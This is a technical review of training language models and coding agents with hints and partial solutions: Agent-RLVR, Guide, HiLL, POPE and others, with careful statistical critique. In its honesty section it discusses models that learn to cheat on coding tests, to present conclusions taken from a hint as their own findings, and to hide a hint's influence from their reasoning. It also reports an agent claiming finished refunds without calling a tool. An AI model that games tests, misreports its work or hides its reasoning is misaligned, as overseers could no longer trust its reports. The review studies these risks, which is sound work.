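Imitating unhinted successes alone produced 11.4 of the 13 points. The effect of the hints is best isolated by comparing the two DPO models, which scored 19.8% without hinted data and 22.4% with it. However, the researchers didn't replace the hinted data they left out, so the unhinted model also had fewer pairs to learn from.

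The hints had a modest effect on the attempts themselves. The average number of successful attempts across the 817 tasks rose from 138 to 165, and the share that produced no patch fell from 8.7% to 7.2%. If the 27 additional successes all came from retries, the hints turned about 4% of the 679 failures into successes. That rate is low, given that a teacher that had read the solution had just told the agent which file to edit. Some of the 27 might also have succeeded on a second try without a hint, which the researchers did not test. They also did not test the three types of hint separately, so the results don't show whether the plan, the feedback or the location helped most.

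Da and colleagues report each score with a margin, such as 22.4% ± 3.6, which they label a standard deviation but which is close to a 95% confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ pass-or-fail questions as $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$. For 22.4% of 500 tasks this is 1.86 points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.65. The other margins match this calculation to within about a tenth of a point.

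The standard error of the difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. This gives the 2.6-point gain from hints a margin of error of about 5.1 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 7.7. The full 13-point improvement over the untrained model has a margin of error of 4.5 points and is clearly real.

When two models answer the same questions, Miller recommends comparing them question by question, which is a more sensitive test. The 2.6-point difference amounts to 13 more tasks solved, 112 instead of 99. That would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than about 44 of the 500 tasks. The researchers do not report how many they disagreed on.

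Chance differences between runs of the same agent are a further reason for caution. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in twelve configurations on SWE-bench Verified, ten times each. The best and worst runs of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most likely token, did not remove the variation, because small numerical differences still made attempts diverge. Da and colleagues used temperature zero for their single-attempt scores. Several configurations had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, which means two runs of an identical agent would differ by 2.6 points or more about one time in five.

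*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites the same team's estimate that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs and a one-point gain about 36. By the same scaling, detecting a 2.6-point gain would take five or six runs.

The gap between the two DPO models was wider when each could make 32 attempts per task. The model trained with hinted data solved 38.4% of tasks at least once, compared with 34.2% for the model trained without it. Da and colleagues take this as a sign that hints taught the model to produce more varied correct solutions. The result fits the purpose of the method, since hints are supposed to help the agent solve tasks it otherwise never would. But the 4.2-point gap is still smaller than the margin of about 6.0 points for an unpaired comparison. That the gap widened between one and 32 attempts adds little independent support, because the scores being compared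 count many of the same attempts.

The researchers also report a score of 27.8% using extra computation at test time. They trained a separate reward model on the passing and failing patches, had the agent write 32 patches for each task, and submitted the one that the reward model scored highest. A perfect selector would have reached 38.4%, so the reward model achieved about a third of the possible improvement over a single attempt.

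The training data included Claude's own attempts, so the agent may have learned some of its skill from Claude more directly than through hints. Da and colleagues do not say how many of these attempts there were. An earlier Claude model scored 50.8% with the full version of Agentless, so its successor's solutions were probably valuable examples. To the extent that the agent learned from them, Agent-RLVR is ordinary imitation of a stronger model.

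The experiments also covered only one round of the method. In a second round, the improved agent would have made new attempts and received new hints for its remaining failures. Da and colleagues expect online training, in which the attempts always come from the current model, to work better, but they did not try it.

Comparing Agent-RLVR's score with DeepSWE's 42.2% would show little about the value of hints, because the two started from different models and used different tools. The tools can affect the score more than the training does. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the open-weight model Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with a minimal set of tools and 34.9% with the set used to train DeepSWE. DeepSWE averaged 34.4% over ten runs with the tools it was trained on, almost eight points below the 42.2% that Together AI reported.

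### Why a hinted success can be a poor example

Fine-tuning did worse with hinted attempts (16.8%) than without them (20.8%). Like the gain from hints, this four-point loss is uncertain, because it is smaller than the margin of error of about 4.8 points. But other experiments point in the same direction, some with much larger effects.

Da and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to the guidance prompt. This would make sense if the hints were still in the prompts during fine-tuning, although their algorithm for DPO removes them. A model trained with hints in its prompts can come to depend on them. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a small model trained on maths problems with hints learned to copy them, and failed when the experimenters removed or replaced them.

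Deleting the hint prevents this, but the attempt may still depend on what the hint contained. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems, with and without the full solution in its prompt. With the solution, its score rose from 0.30 to 0.98, but its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and its use of words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" fell from 183 per answer to nine.

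Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers it had written unaided, and another on 800 correct answers it had written with the solution in view. The training prompts did not include the solutions. The original model scored 54.8% on AIME 2024, a set of competition math problems. The first copy scored 51.0%, while the second scored only 20.2%. The second copy had apparently learned to write as if the solution were available, and so stopped checking its work on problems where it was not.

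An agent given a hint might open the right file without searching for it. This looks like an efficient success in training, but the deployed agent won't have the hint and won't know which file to open. *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that agents given detailed hints copied from them directly. In simulated household tasks, where some hints listed a full sequence of correct actions, 71% to 89% of the agents' actions appeared word for word in the hint. In a customer-service simulation, one model sometimes reported a finished refund or order change without calling a single tool. Of 130 such attempts, 116 quoted an order number or price from the hint. A verifier would reject those attempts because nothing in the database had changed, but it would accept a copied sequence of actions that completed the task.

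Less revealing hints may therefore be more useful for training, even if they help fewer attempts succeed. When Kim and colleagues gave their model only the short written solution, without the long reasoning behind it, the model scored lower, at 0.78, but its responses kept most of their usual length and expressions of doubt. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of research on models that act as their own teachers, likewise favours critiques of a specific error over complete solutions. Of Agent-RLVR's three types of hint, environment feedback is closest to such a critique, while the file location gives the agent something it would normally have to find itself.

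None of this explains why hinted attempts would hurt in fine-tuning but help in DPO. Both differences may be noise. Alternatively, the DPO stage may have given the model less opportunity to absorb the style of the hinted attempts, since it made one pass through the data instead of five and used a tenth of fine-tuning's learning rate.

### Explaining the work as if there had been no hint

The instruction to reason as if no hint had been given is meant to produce reasoning that still makes sense after the trainer deletes the hint and only the bug report remains. Without this instruction, the agent might write "the hint says the bug is in the writing function, so I will start there". A model trained on many such sentences, with the hints deleted, could learn to cite hints that don't exist.

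Telling a model not to mention a hint can remove the mention more easily than the hint's influence. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a similar instruction in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*. They gave a model a question and its answer, and asked it to write the reasoning that connects them. In one version they also told it not to reveal the answer until the end. They measured how many of the answer's distinctive words appeared in the reasoning, and how much seeing the answer increased the model's certainty about each next token. They scaled both measures so that reasoning written without the answer scores low and a copy of the answer scores high.

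The instruction lowered the overlap in words slightly, from 41.9 to 40.2, but raised the dependence on the answer from 47.5 to 52.5. Peng and colleagues compare this to the difficulty people have in not thinking of a white bear. On this explanation, the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid giving it away. The measurements show that reasoning can depend more on the answer even when it looks more independent, but they don't establish this mechanism.

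Models trained on this reasoning, without the answer in view, did not recover the lost ability. An eight-billion-parameter model scored 70.0% on AIME 2025 before training, 33.3% after training on ordinary answer-guided reasoning, and 35.0% when the reasoning had been written under the concealment instruction. Part of the drop came from the training data, which contained little competition maths. Scores were higher when the model writing the reasoning first outlined abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without giving any values, and then filled in the outline. Training on that reasoning gave 40.0%, or 44.2% when a model specially trained to write such outlines produced it.

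An instruction used to generate training data can affect the trained model even though that model never sees the instruction. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) had five models solve problems under an instruction not to express doubt, then fine-tuned each on 800 of its own correct solutions. All five got worse on AIME 2024, and the strongest fell from 80.0% to 43.3%.

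The post *training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, published on the Alignment Forum in August 2025, bears more directly on honesty. It describes an experiment in which researchers used a prompt to encourage a model to cheat on coding tests, discarded every solution that cheated, deleted the prompt, and trained models on the remaining honest solutions. GPT-4o cheated more often afterwards. GPT-4.1, which had already cheated frequently, cheated less, but still more than it did after training with the prompt left in. The researchers report in the discussion of the post that half of the reasoning in the training data mentioned a test case and about a third stated an intention to pass the tests. The models seem to have learned some of that reasoning along with the honest solutions. The dataset had only 146 examples.

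Agent-RLVR follows the same sequence of adding a prompt, filtering by outcome, deleting the prompt and training on what remains. Da and colleagues did not test whether their agent's explanations became less honest, and none of these other experiments measured whether telling a model to reason as if it had no hint affects its honesty. Any such effect is inferred from related cases.

The most likely harm is that the agent learns to misreport why it believes something. In a hinted attempt, it might write that the error "probably originates in the writing function" after reading only the bug report, when it actually got that idea from the teacher. A model trained on this text learns to state conclusions that its evidence doesn't support and to present them as its own findings, even though it has no hint to conceal.

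Learning to hide a real influence would be a different fault, and a more serious one for anyone who reads a model's reasoning to check on its behaviour. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a model that changed its answer to match a misleading hint while its written reasoning stayed nearly the same and never mentioned the hint. Agent-RLVR's published algorithm would not directly reward this, because it deletes the hint before the update. However, the researchers' remark about overfitting to the guidance prompt could imply that the hint and the instruction stayed in the prompt during training in their fine-tuning test. If so, the model would have been learning to use a hint while writing as though it had none.

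There is some evidence on the other side. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful, so silence about a hint does not by itself prove deception. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) tracked how often a customer-service agent revealed information that only its teacher had seen, and found no increase as training went on. But that test measures leaks of specific facts, and an agent could pass it while still giving reasons it had no grounds for. A trainer can also keep the feedback in the context during training, as FC-SWE does, so that the agent can refer to it openly instead of having to pretend.

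## Guide: hints only when every attempt fails

Da and colleagues trained their agent on successes it reached with hints, without adjusting for how rarely it would have reached them unaided. In the same month, June 2025, another team at Scale AI published *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (Nath, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which introduces Guide, a method that does adjust for this. Guide gives the model a hint only on problems where all its attempts without one have failed, and the update gives less weight to tokens that the hint made more likely. The team tested Guide on mathematics, where an attempt is one written solution, with no tools or environment.

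### Plain and hinted attempts in one group

Guide-GRPO starts with $k$ plain attempts at each problem. If any of them succeeds, training continues as usual. If all fail, the same model makes $k$ more attempts with a hint added to the problem, and the algorithm compares all $2k$ attempts as a single group. Suppose eight plain attempts fail and four of the eight hinted ones succeed. The mean reward is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure, hinted or not, gets −0.58. Even if all eight hinted attempts succeed, the model can still learn from the comparison because the plain failures stay in the group.

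Nath and colleagues had GPT-4o write the hints in advance from each problem and a human-written solution. They asked for three to five hints per problem, from a general principle to a more direct suggestion, without calculations that would do the student's reasoning. For a problem that gives the area of a square playground and asks for the length of a side, the first hint is to think about how a square's area relates to its sides. These hints are closer to Agent-RLVR's plans than to its file locations.

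### Correcting for the missing hint

Training should improve the model as it works from the problem $x$ alone, but the hinted attempts come from the model working with both $x$ and a hint $h$. Importance weighting is the standard correction for samples drawn from the wrong distribution. For any quantity $f(y)$ that depends on the attempt $y$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x,h)\,\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,h)}\,f(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x,h)}\!\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x,h)}\,f(y)\right]$$

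The first step multiplies and divides by $\pi(y\mid x,h)$. This turns the average over plain attempts into an average over hinted ones, with each hinted attempt weighted by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with it.

For a whole solution, that ratio is a product of hundreds of token ratios and can become vanishingly small. Guide applies the correction to each token separately:

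$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,\,h,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is everything written before token $t$, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version that produced the attempts. Suppose a hint suggests a substitution, and the token that begins it has probability 0.5 with the hint and 0.05 without it. The weight is $0.05/0.5 = 0.1$, so this token contributes a tenth as much to the update as it otherwise would. A routine token with probability 0.9 with or without the hint keeps a weight of 1. Weighting each token separately is an approximation, since it ignores how likely the model was to reach that point in the solution without the hint.

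Training became unstable when Nath and colleagues put the old model's unhinted probability in the denominator of the probability ratio. That ratio starts at 1 for every token, so it treats a hinted attempt as if the model had written it unaided. They also removed GRPO's clipping, which is designed for ratios close to 1, because it made training diverge after about 50 steps.

Guide also multiplies each weight by $1/(P_{90}+w_t)$, where $P_{90}$ is the 90th percentile of the weights in that attempt. If $P_{90}$ is 1, the substitution token counts about 18% as much as the routine token, instead of 10%. This partly undoes the correction so that the model learns more from tokens it rarely writes.

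### A theorem that favours problems just out of reach

According to a theorem by Nath and colleagues, a single, sufficiently small update with Guide improves the expected score on unsolved problems more than one with plain GRPO, as long as hinted attempts have a positive advantage on average. This condition is weak because, when every plain attempt has scored zero, one hinted success is enough to raise the hinted attempts' average score above the group's mean.

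The size of the extra gain is less encouraging. For a problem that the model solves without a hint with probability $p$, it is proportional to

$$(1-p)^k \cdot \mathbb{E}[\tilde{A}] \cdot p$$

The first factor is the chance that all $k$ plain attempts fail, which is when the model gets a hint. The second is the average advantage of the hinted attempts. The third is $p$, the model's chance of succeeding unaided, so the gain disappears if that chance is zero. Raising the log-probability of a correct solution multiplies its probability, so a tiny probability usually stays tiny.

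With eight attempts and a constant average advantage, the gain is largest at $p = 1/9$ and about 44 times smaller at $p = 0.001$. A language model never gives a solution a probability of exactly zero, but on a long task the probability can be so close to zero that the gain is negligible.

The proof leaves the importance weight out of the update, although small weights would reduce the gain further. A second result is meant to show that hinting only after failure works better than hinting every time, but the last step of its proof has a sign error. The case for selective hints therefore depends on the experiments.

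### Results on maths benchmarks

Before adding hints, Nath and colleagues examined what models learn from ordinary GRPO. They trained five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on maths, science and coding problems. At every size, most of the test problems that a model learned to solve on one attempt were ones it had solved at least once in 16 tries before the training. Every model also learned to solve some problems that it had previously failed all 16 times.

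Guide was based on the reasoning that if training mostly turns occasional successes into reliable ones, then hints that produce more occasional successes should give training more to reinforce. However, 16 failed attempts are weak evidence that a problem is new. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will fail 16 times in a row 72% of the time.

To test Guide itself, the researchers trained models on about 94,000 maths problems and averaged the scores on seven benchmarks, with no hints at test time.

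| Model and length limit | GRPO, pass@1 | Guide, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@16 | Guide, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | 49.3% | 51.0% | 67.1% | 70.2% |
| 7 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 49.3% | 49.6% | 68.4% | 72.2% |
| 32 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | 52.9% | 56.3% | 71.8% | 74.1% |

The headline gain of up to 4% is the rise of nearly four points in pass@16 in the second row, where pass@1 hardly changed. The largest gain in pass@1 was 3.4 points, with the larger model. More than half of that came from AIME 2024, a competition with only 30 problems, on which the score rose from 20.0% to 32.7%. On the same competition, the smaller model with the longer limit scored ten points lower with Guide than with GRPO. The reported error margins come from repeated answers by one trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. Guide also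 makes up to twice as many attempts on each problem it fails, which may account for part of the gain.

The clearest result is that always giving hints works worse than giving them only when most attempts fail. The model scored 51.0% (first row) when it got hints only after every plain attempt failed, and 50.5% when it got them whenever fewer than a quarter succeeded. When it always had a hint, its score without one fell to 41.0%, eight points below GRPO without any hints and less than three points above the untrained model.

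### Training the hint writer

The content of a hint matters as well as its timing. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts* that when hints gave away part of the solution, training rewards rose quickly but accuracy on test problems without hints stagnated. Their method, HINT, gives only abstract advice, again after every attempt has failed. It computes the update from the question without the hint, and gives less weight to groups whose updates are erratic or stray too far from the current policy. On four maths benchmarks, HINT scored two to five points higher than GRPO with each of three starting models.

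*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to write better hints. When all eight attempts at a question fail, this hint writer reads the question, one of the failed attempts and the reference solution, and proposes four hints. The main model then makes eight attempts with each hint. The method, HiLL, rewards the hint writer for hints that lead to a mix of successes and failures, and whose successful attempts would have been likely without the hint.

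To measure the second property, Xia and colleagues define the reliance of an attempt $\tau$ at question $q$ on hint $h$:

$$\rho(\tau) = \log \pi(\tau\mid q+h) - \log \pi(\tau\mid q)$$

This is the negative logarithm of the importance ratio for the whole attempt. The substitution token whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.5 would add $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$.

Average reliance over the successful attempts, $\rho_c$, puts a floor under the model's chance of succeeding without the hint. Let $p_h$ and $p$ be the chances of success with and without it. The probability of a particular correct attempt is the chance of success multiplied by the probability of that attempt among the correct ones. Taking logarithms and averaging over hinted successes gives

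$$\rho_c = \log\frac{p_h}{p} + D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \ge p_h\, e^{-\rho_c}$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the hint changes the mix of correct solutions, and it is never negative. If half the hinted attempts succeed and their average reliance is 2, the model must succeed without the hint at least 6.8% of the time.

Xia and colleagues present this as a result about transfer, but the bound describes the model before the update, so it cannot guarantee that training on a hinted success will help. The bound also implies that no hint can make success likely on a nearly hopeless problem while keeping reliance low. Raising the chance of success from one in a million to one half, for example, requires a reliance of at least 13. HiLL therefore favors hints for solutions that the model could almost have found. Guide's theorem similarly predicts the most benefit for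 problems just out of reach.

In practice, reliance adds up over hundreds of tokens until the bound says almost nothing, so HiLL divides it by the length of the attempt. The reward for a hint is then

$$R = \left[1-\hat p_h^{\,8}-(1-\hat p_h)^8\right]\cdot e^{-\max(\hat\rho,\,0)/0.3}$$

where $\hat p_h$ is the share of the eight hinted attempts that succeed and $\hat\rho$ is the reliance per token. A hint that produces four successes with a reliance of 0.2 earns about 0.51. One that produces a single success with a reliance of 0.02 earns about 0.61, so the hint writer learns to prefer the less helpful hint.

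With the reliance penalty, the hints became shorter and more general. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, HiLL wrote an 18-word hint suggesting that the solver express the intersection point in terms of a parameter and then eliminate the parameter. One of eight attempts succeeded. A version without the penalty wrote a 108-word hint that set up the coordinates and equations, and three of eight attempts succeeded.

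Another published example shows a weakness of dividing reliance by solution length. The question asks for the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is 25, and HiLL's hint mentions a result "just above 25". Such a leak barely lowers the reward. If a hint raises the probability of the answer from 1% to 90%, it adds 4.5 to the total reliance, but only 0.015 per token in a 300-token solution, which lowers the reward by 5%.

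On maths benchmarks without hints, a three-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 24.6% after training with HiLL and 21.9% with GRPO. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 44.2% with HiLL and 41.1% with GRPO. The reliance penalty accounted for 0.9 points of the Llama model's gain and 1.5 points of the Qwen model's. Average scores on two tests of science and general knowledge also rose, by 2.2 points for the Llama model and 3.6 for the Qwen model. Each training step took 3.8 times as long as with GRPO for the Llama model and 2.6 times as long for the Qwen model. Xia and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of each run by its accuracy and took the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so differences of a point or two are uncertain.

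Unlike Guide, HiLL keeps the hint in the prompt during the update. The update therefore doesn't directly teach the model to write the same solution without the hint, so the gains depend on the model carrying over what it learned.

### Faster learning, narrower transfer

In *The Generalization Spectrum* (June 2026), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested how far such learning generalizes. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 64 competitive programming problems, with or without hints, which were either pseudocode or a statement of the key idea. They then tested the model on the same problems in Python and in C++, versions with a new story, different problems from the same family of algorithms, and unrelated problems.

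| Training | Updates | Same problem | In C++ | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26% | 24% | 29% | 24% | 22% |
| GRPO | 60 | 41% | 34% | 32% | 24% | 29% |
| GRPO | 120 | 51% | 46% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| GRPO | 170 | 60% | 54% | 38% | 33% | 35% |
| Hint: key idea | 60 | 60% | 56% | 35% | 22% | 29% |
| Hint: key idea | 110 | 70% | 63% | 42% | 21% | 30% |
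| Hint: pseudocode | 70 | 60% | 57% | 38% | 23% | 27% |

The two hinted models solved 60% of the training problems after 60 or 70 updates, while the GRPO model needed 170. At that level, all three models did about equally well on close variants of the training problems, but the hinted models scored 10 or 11 points lower than the GRPO model on problems from the same family and 6 to 8 points lower on unrelated ones. On the same-family problems, the hinted models did no better than the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hints make successes easier to find but make what the model learns specific to the particular problem.

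Matching the models on the training problems means comparing one after 60 updates with the other after 170. After 60 updates each, GRPO and the key-idea model did almost equally well on distant problems. They diverged later on same-family problems, where GRPO improved from 24% to 33% between 60 and 120 updates while the key-idea model stayed at about 21% through update 110. On unrelated problems, both scored 30%. The evidence for narrower transfer is therefore stronger for related problems than for unrelated ones, and it comes from 64 test problems at each distance.

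The model could also already solve each training problem at least once in eight tries. Guide would have withheld many of those hints, so the experiment is a better test of constant hinting than of hints after failure.

### When hints disappear or contain mistakes

Two other studies found that models kept their gains without hints. In *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter*, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model divide each reference solution into steps and rate how hard and how important each step was. The model in training saw the highest-rated steps as hints, with more hints on harder problems. Whenever it had practised a problem a set number of times, it lost the least important remaining hint, until none was left.

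With this schedule, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.6% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 60.8% when the hints stayed throughout. The untrained model scored 55.5%, so the model improved even with permanent hints, unlike in Guide's experiment. This is possibly because the easier problems never had hints, so the model always had some unaided practice. The trained model also beat both the untrained model and a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning at every number of attempts tested, so the hints had apparently not reduced the variety of its solutions. But Fang and colleagues excluded problems that the model never solved, which are the ones for which Guide provides hints.

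*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the guidance is partly wrong. The method, RGPO, reveals a little more of a reference solution each time the model fails a problem and hides a little more after each success. It keeps a hinted attempt only if that attempt scores higher than every attempt made without hints, then trains the model to reproduce it from the question alone.

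In a simulation, hard problems required several difficult decisions, and the reference solutions were systematically wrong about three of the eight kinds of decision. When tested without hints on new hard problems, RGPO scored 99.5%, while GRPO stayed at zero. Imitating the flawed references scored 12.8%, and RGPO without its filter scored about the same. A model that always saw the full reference during training fell to 1%, or chance, when the reference was removed. RGPO kept an average of 7.4 hinted attempts per run, which was enough because the same decisions came up in many problems, though real problems may overlap much less.

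RGPO omits Guide's importance weight, and this affects learning on very hard problems. Phan and colleagues analyse a toy model with one right and one wrong answer, assuming that a strong enough hint works reasonably often. As the initial chance of success falls from 1% to one in a million, their bound on RGPO's learning time grows about threefold, while the minimum learning time for GRPO grows 10,000-fold. In the same model, Guide's weight would shrink as the chance of success falls, making its updates smaller.

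Dropping the weight makes the model imitate steps it had no basis for taking, which did great damage in Kim and colleagues' experiment. RGPO reduces this risk by giving imitation a small weight alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. But its filter checks only the score. In one published example, the model first gives the correct answer, 36, in the wrong format, then reaches it in a later attempt through an irrelevant passage about perfect numbers.

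On four maths benchmarks, RGPO raised a three-billion-parameter model's average from 16.1% to 26.8%, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for HINT. These baselines look weak, because Wang and colleagues report 29.0% for GRPO and 33.8% for HINT, starting from the same model with the same untrained scores. RGPO's gain over GRPO within Phan and colleagues' own setup is better evidence than the ranking of the three methods.

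### From written solutions to agents

This evidence comes from simulations, maths and short programming problems, with some tests on science and general-knowledge questions. None of it comes from agents on long tasks, and Nath and colleagues leave agents to future work.

Suppose Guide is used to train an agent, and a hint names the file that contains a bug. The agent opens the file at once. If the probability of that action is 0.8 with the hint and 0.002 without it, its weight is 0.002/0.8, or 0.0025. Once the file is open, the hint makes less difference, so the weights on the repair would be close to 1. The agent might therefore learn how to fix the bug after finding it, but almost nothing about how to find it.

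## Agent-G² and POPE: starting partway along an expert's solution

A trainer can also help by doing the first part of the task, but the agent must do that part alone once deployed. Two methods from 2026 handle this differently. POPE, tested on mathematics, puts the opening of a written solution in the prompt and relies on the model to apply what it learns to the original problem. Agent-G², a method for agents, carries out an expert's first actions in the environment, trains the agent to imitate them, and shortens this head start as the agent improves.

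### Working backwards from the goal

The idea comes from robotics. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to slide a ring down a peg and to fit a key into a keyhole, rewarding them only for finishing. When training attempts started from random positions, the arms succeeded about 10% of the time with the ring and 2% with the key. They had learned to finish only from positions where the ring was already on the peg or the key was almost in place. Adding a reward for getting closer to the goal made little difference to results on the ring task and made results on the key task considerably worse.

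The researchers then started training at the goal. From a finished position, their algorithm made short series of random movements and used the positions it reached as new starting positions. After each round of training, it kept the starting positions from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and moved randomly from those to find others a little further away. With this reverse curriculum, the arms learned to succeed from a wide range of distant positions. The method needs only one example of a finished state, not a demonstration, but it also needs a simulator that can start from any position and a task whose movements are reversible.

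Random edits to a repaired program would not produce a plausible half-finished repair, so this way of finding starting points does not carry over to most language tasks. Starting points can also come from demonstrations. *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) used this approach for robots, working backwards along each demonstration before moving on to ordinary starting positions.

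In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models with a method called R³. They give the model nearly all of a correct written solution to complete, then give it less and less. They argue that this makes the amount of training needed grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially. Suppose a solution has ten steps and the model gets each one right a third of the time. It will get all ten right about once in $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, attempts. If it learns the last step first and then works backwards, each new step takes about three attempts, or 30 in total. This assumes that one success is enough to learn a step and that the model doesn't forget earlier ones.

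Performance dropped sharply whenever the researchers moved the starting point back to a new stage. Mixing all the starting points, usually five or six per solution, throughout training worked better. A seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model averaged 61.5% on eight reasoning tasks after ordinary reinforcement learning, 62.8% with staged starting points and 65.6% with mixed ones. Removing the starting points furthest from the answer hurt performance most, while removing the nearest ones had little effect.

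### More exploration did not solve hard problems

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) first tested whether more exploration would let a model solve hard problems without help. They gathered 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, had failed to solve in 128 attempts at each. Such problems are common. In one widely used training set, the model solved fewer than half the problems when given 32 attempts at each. The untrained model could still occasionally solve problems in the hard set, with a success rate of 0.57% per attempt in a later evaluation.

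The researchers first tried an entropy bonus. The randomness of the model's choices grew out of control early in training, as it had for DeepSWE's developers, and the model solved about as few problems as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

They then raised the upper clipping limit, as DeepSWE's developers had done, but on these problems this made the model's output more random without making more of the problems solvable. Qu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the low-probability tokens in a rare success. These are often words such as "wait" or "maybe" that signal a change of direction. A single update makes these words more likely but is not enough to teach the reasoning that followed them, so the model changes direction more often and then continues almost at random.

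A third approach was to train directly for pass@k. The version they used rewards a failed attempt when it is in the same set of $k$ attempts as a success, because the set as a whole has succeeded. With eight attempts and $k = 4$, a lone success receives 0.5 and each failure 0.21. This encourages variety but reduces the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. If all eight attempts fail, every reward is still zero. Results got worse as $k$ increased.

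### Ray interference

The researchers also tested whether a model could instead learn skills on easy problems and combine them to solve hard ones. When they added 256 problems that the model solved about 30% of the time, it improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below what it reached by training on the hard problems alone. When they added problems with a 60% success rate, the model could solve even fewer of the hard problems. In a smaller experiment with one easy and one hard problem, the easy problem greatly slowed learning on the hard one if the two were unrelated, and slowed it less if they were related.

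Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, an effect that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, named after a graph that looks like the fish. It occurs when improving at one task makes the model worse at another, and when the model learns slowly from tasks it does badly on. Their smallest example has two tasks that share a parameter, which each task pulls in the opposite direction. If $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the success rates, they change at the rates

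$$\dot J_1 = 2u_1^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad \dot J_2 = 2u_2^2 - u_1u_2, \qquad u_i = J_i(1-J_i)$$

The first term in each rate is the improvement from a task's own attempts, and the second is the loss caused by the other task. Suppose the model solves the easy task 30% of the time and the hard one 1% of the time. Then $u_1 = 0.21$ and $u_2 = 0.0099$. The easy task improves at a rate of 0.086, while the hard task gets worse at a rate of 0.002. The hard task can recover only when the model has almost mastered the easy one. Even if the hard task were still at 1% when the easy task reached 99%, it would improve nearly 900 times more slowly than the easy task did at the start.

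The factor $J_i$ appears because the policy produces its own training data, and a policy that rarely succeeds has little to reinforce. When a model learns from correct answers instead, the factor disappears, so the model learns most from the tasks it does worst on. Guidance can also help with hard tasks. If providing the opening of a solution raised the hard task's success rate to 30% as well, both tasks would improve at a rate of 0.044.

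Schaul and colleagues caution that many complex systems train without such plateaus, and part of what Qu and colleagues saw may simply be due to fewer attempts at the hard problems. If training drew evenly from all problems, adding 1,000 easy ones would leave the hard ones with a fifth of the attempts. But with guidance, the model learned much more about the hard problems from a similarly diluted mixture, so a shortage of attempts does not by itself prevent learning.

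### POPE: an opening in the prompt

POPE stands for privileged on-policy exploration. For each hard problem, the researchers take a human-written solution, cut it at several evenly spaced points to get openings of different lengths, and choose the shortest one from which the untrained model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, they use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. They then train the model on equal numbers of guided and unguided copies of the hard problems. The guided copies include the opening and an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.

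The opening of the expert's solution is part of the prompt, so updates don't train the model to reproduce it. Unlike Guide, POPE chooses its hard problems in advance and keeps this help in the prompt during the update.

One problem asks for the smallest upper limit on a sum of fractions, each comparing a number with the ones that follow it. The opening of the expert's solution defines some notation and proposes a sequence in which each number is a fixed multiple of the one before. After training, the model working unaided did not use that sequence, but it did look for extreme patterns that would make the sum large.

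Qu and colleagues' explanation is that guided attempts teach the model to finish from a promising intermediate point, so an unaided attempt then only has to reach a similar point. Reasoning models often restate the problem, check earlier steps and go back to try something else. A guided attempt therefore also goes through some of the steps between the question and the end of the opening, which helps the model get that far unaided.

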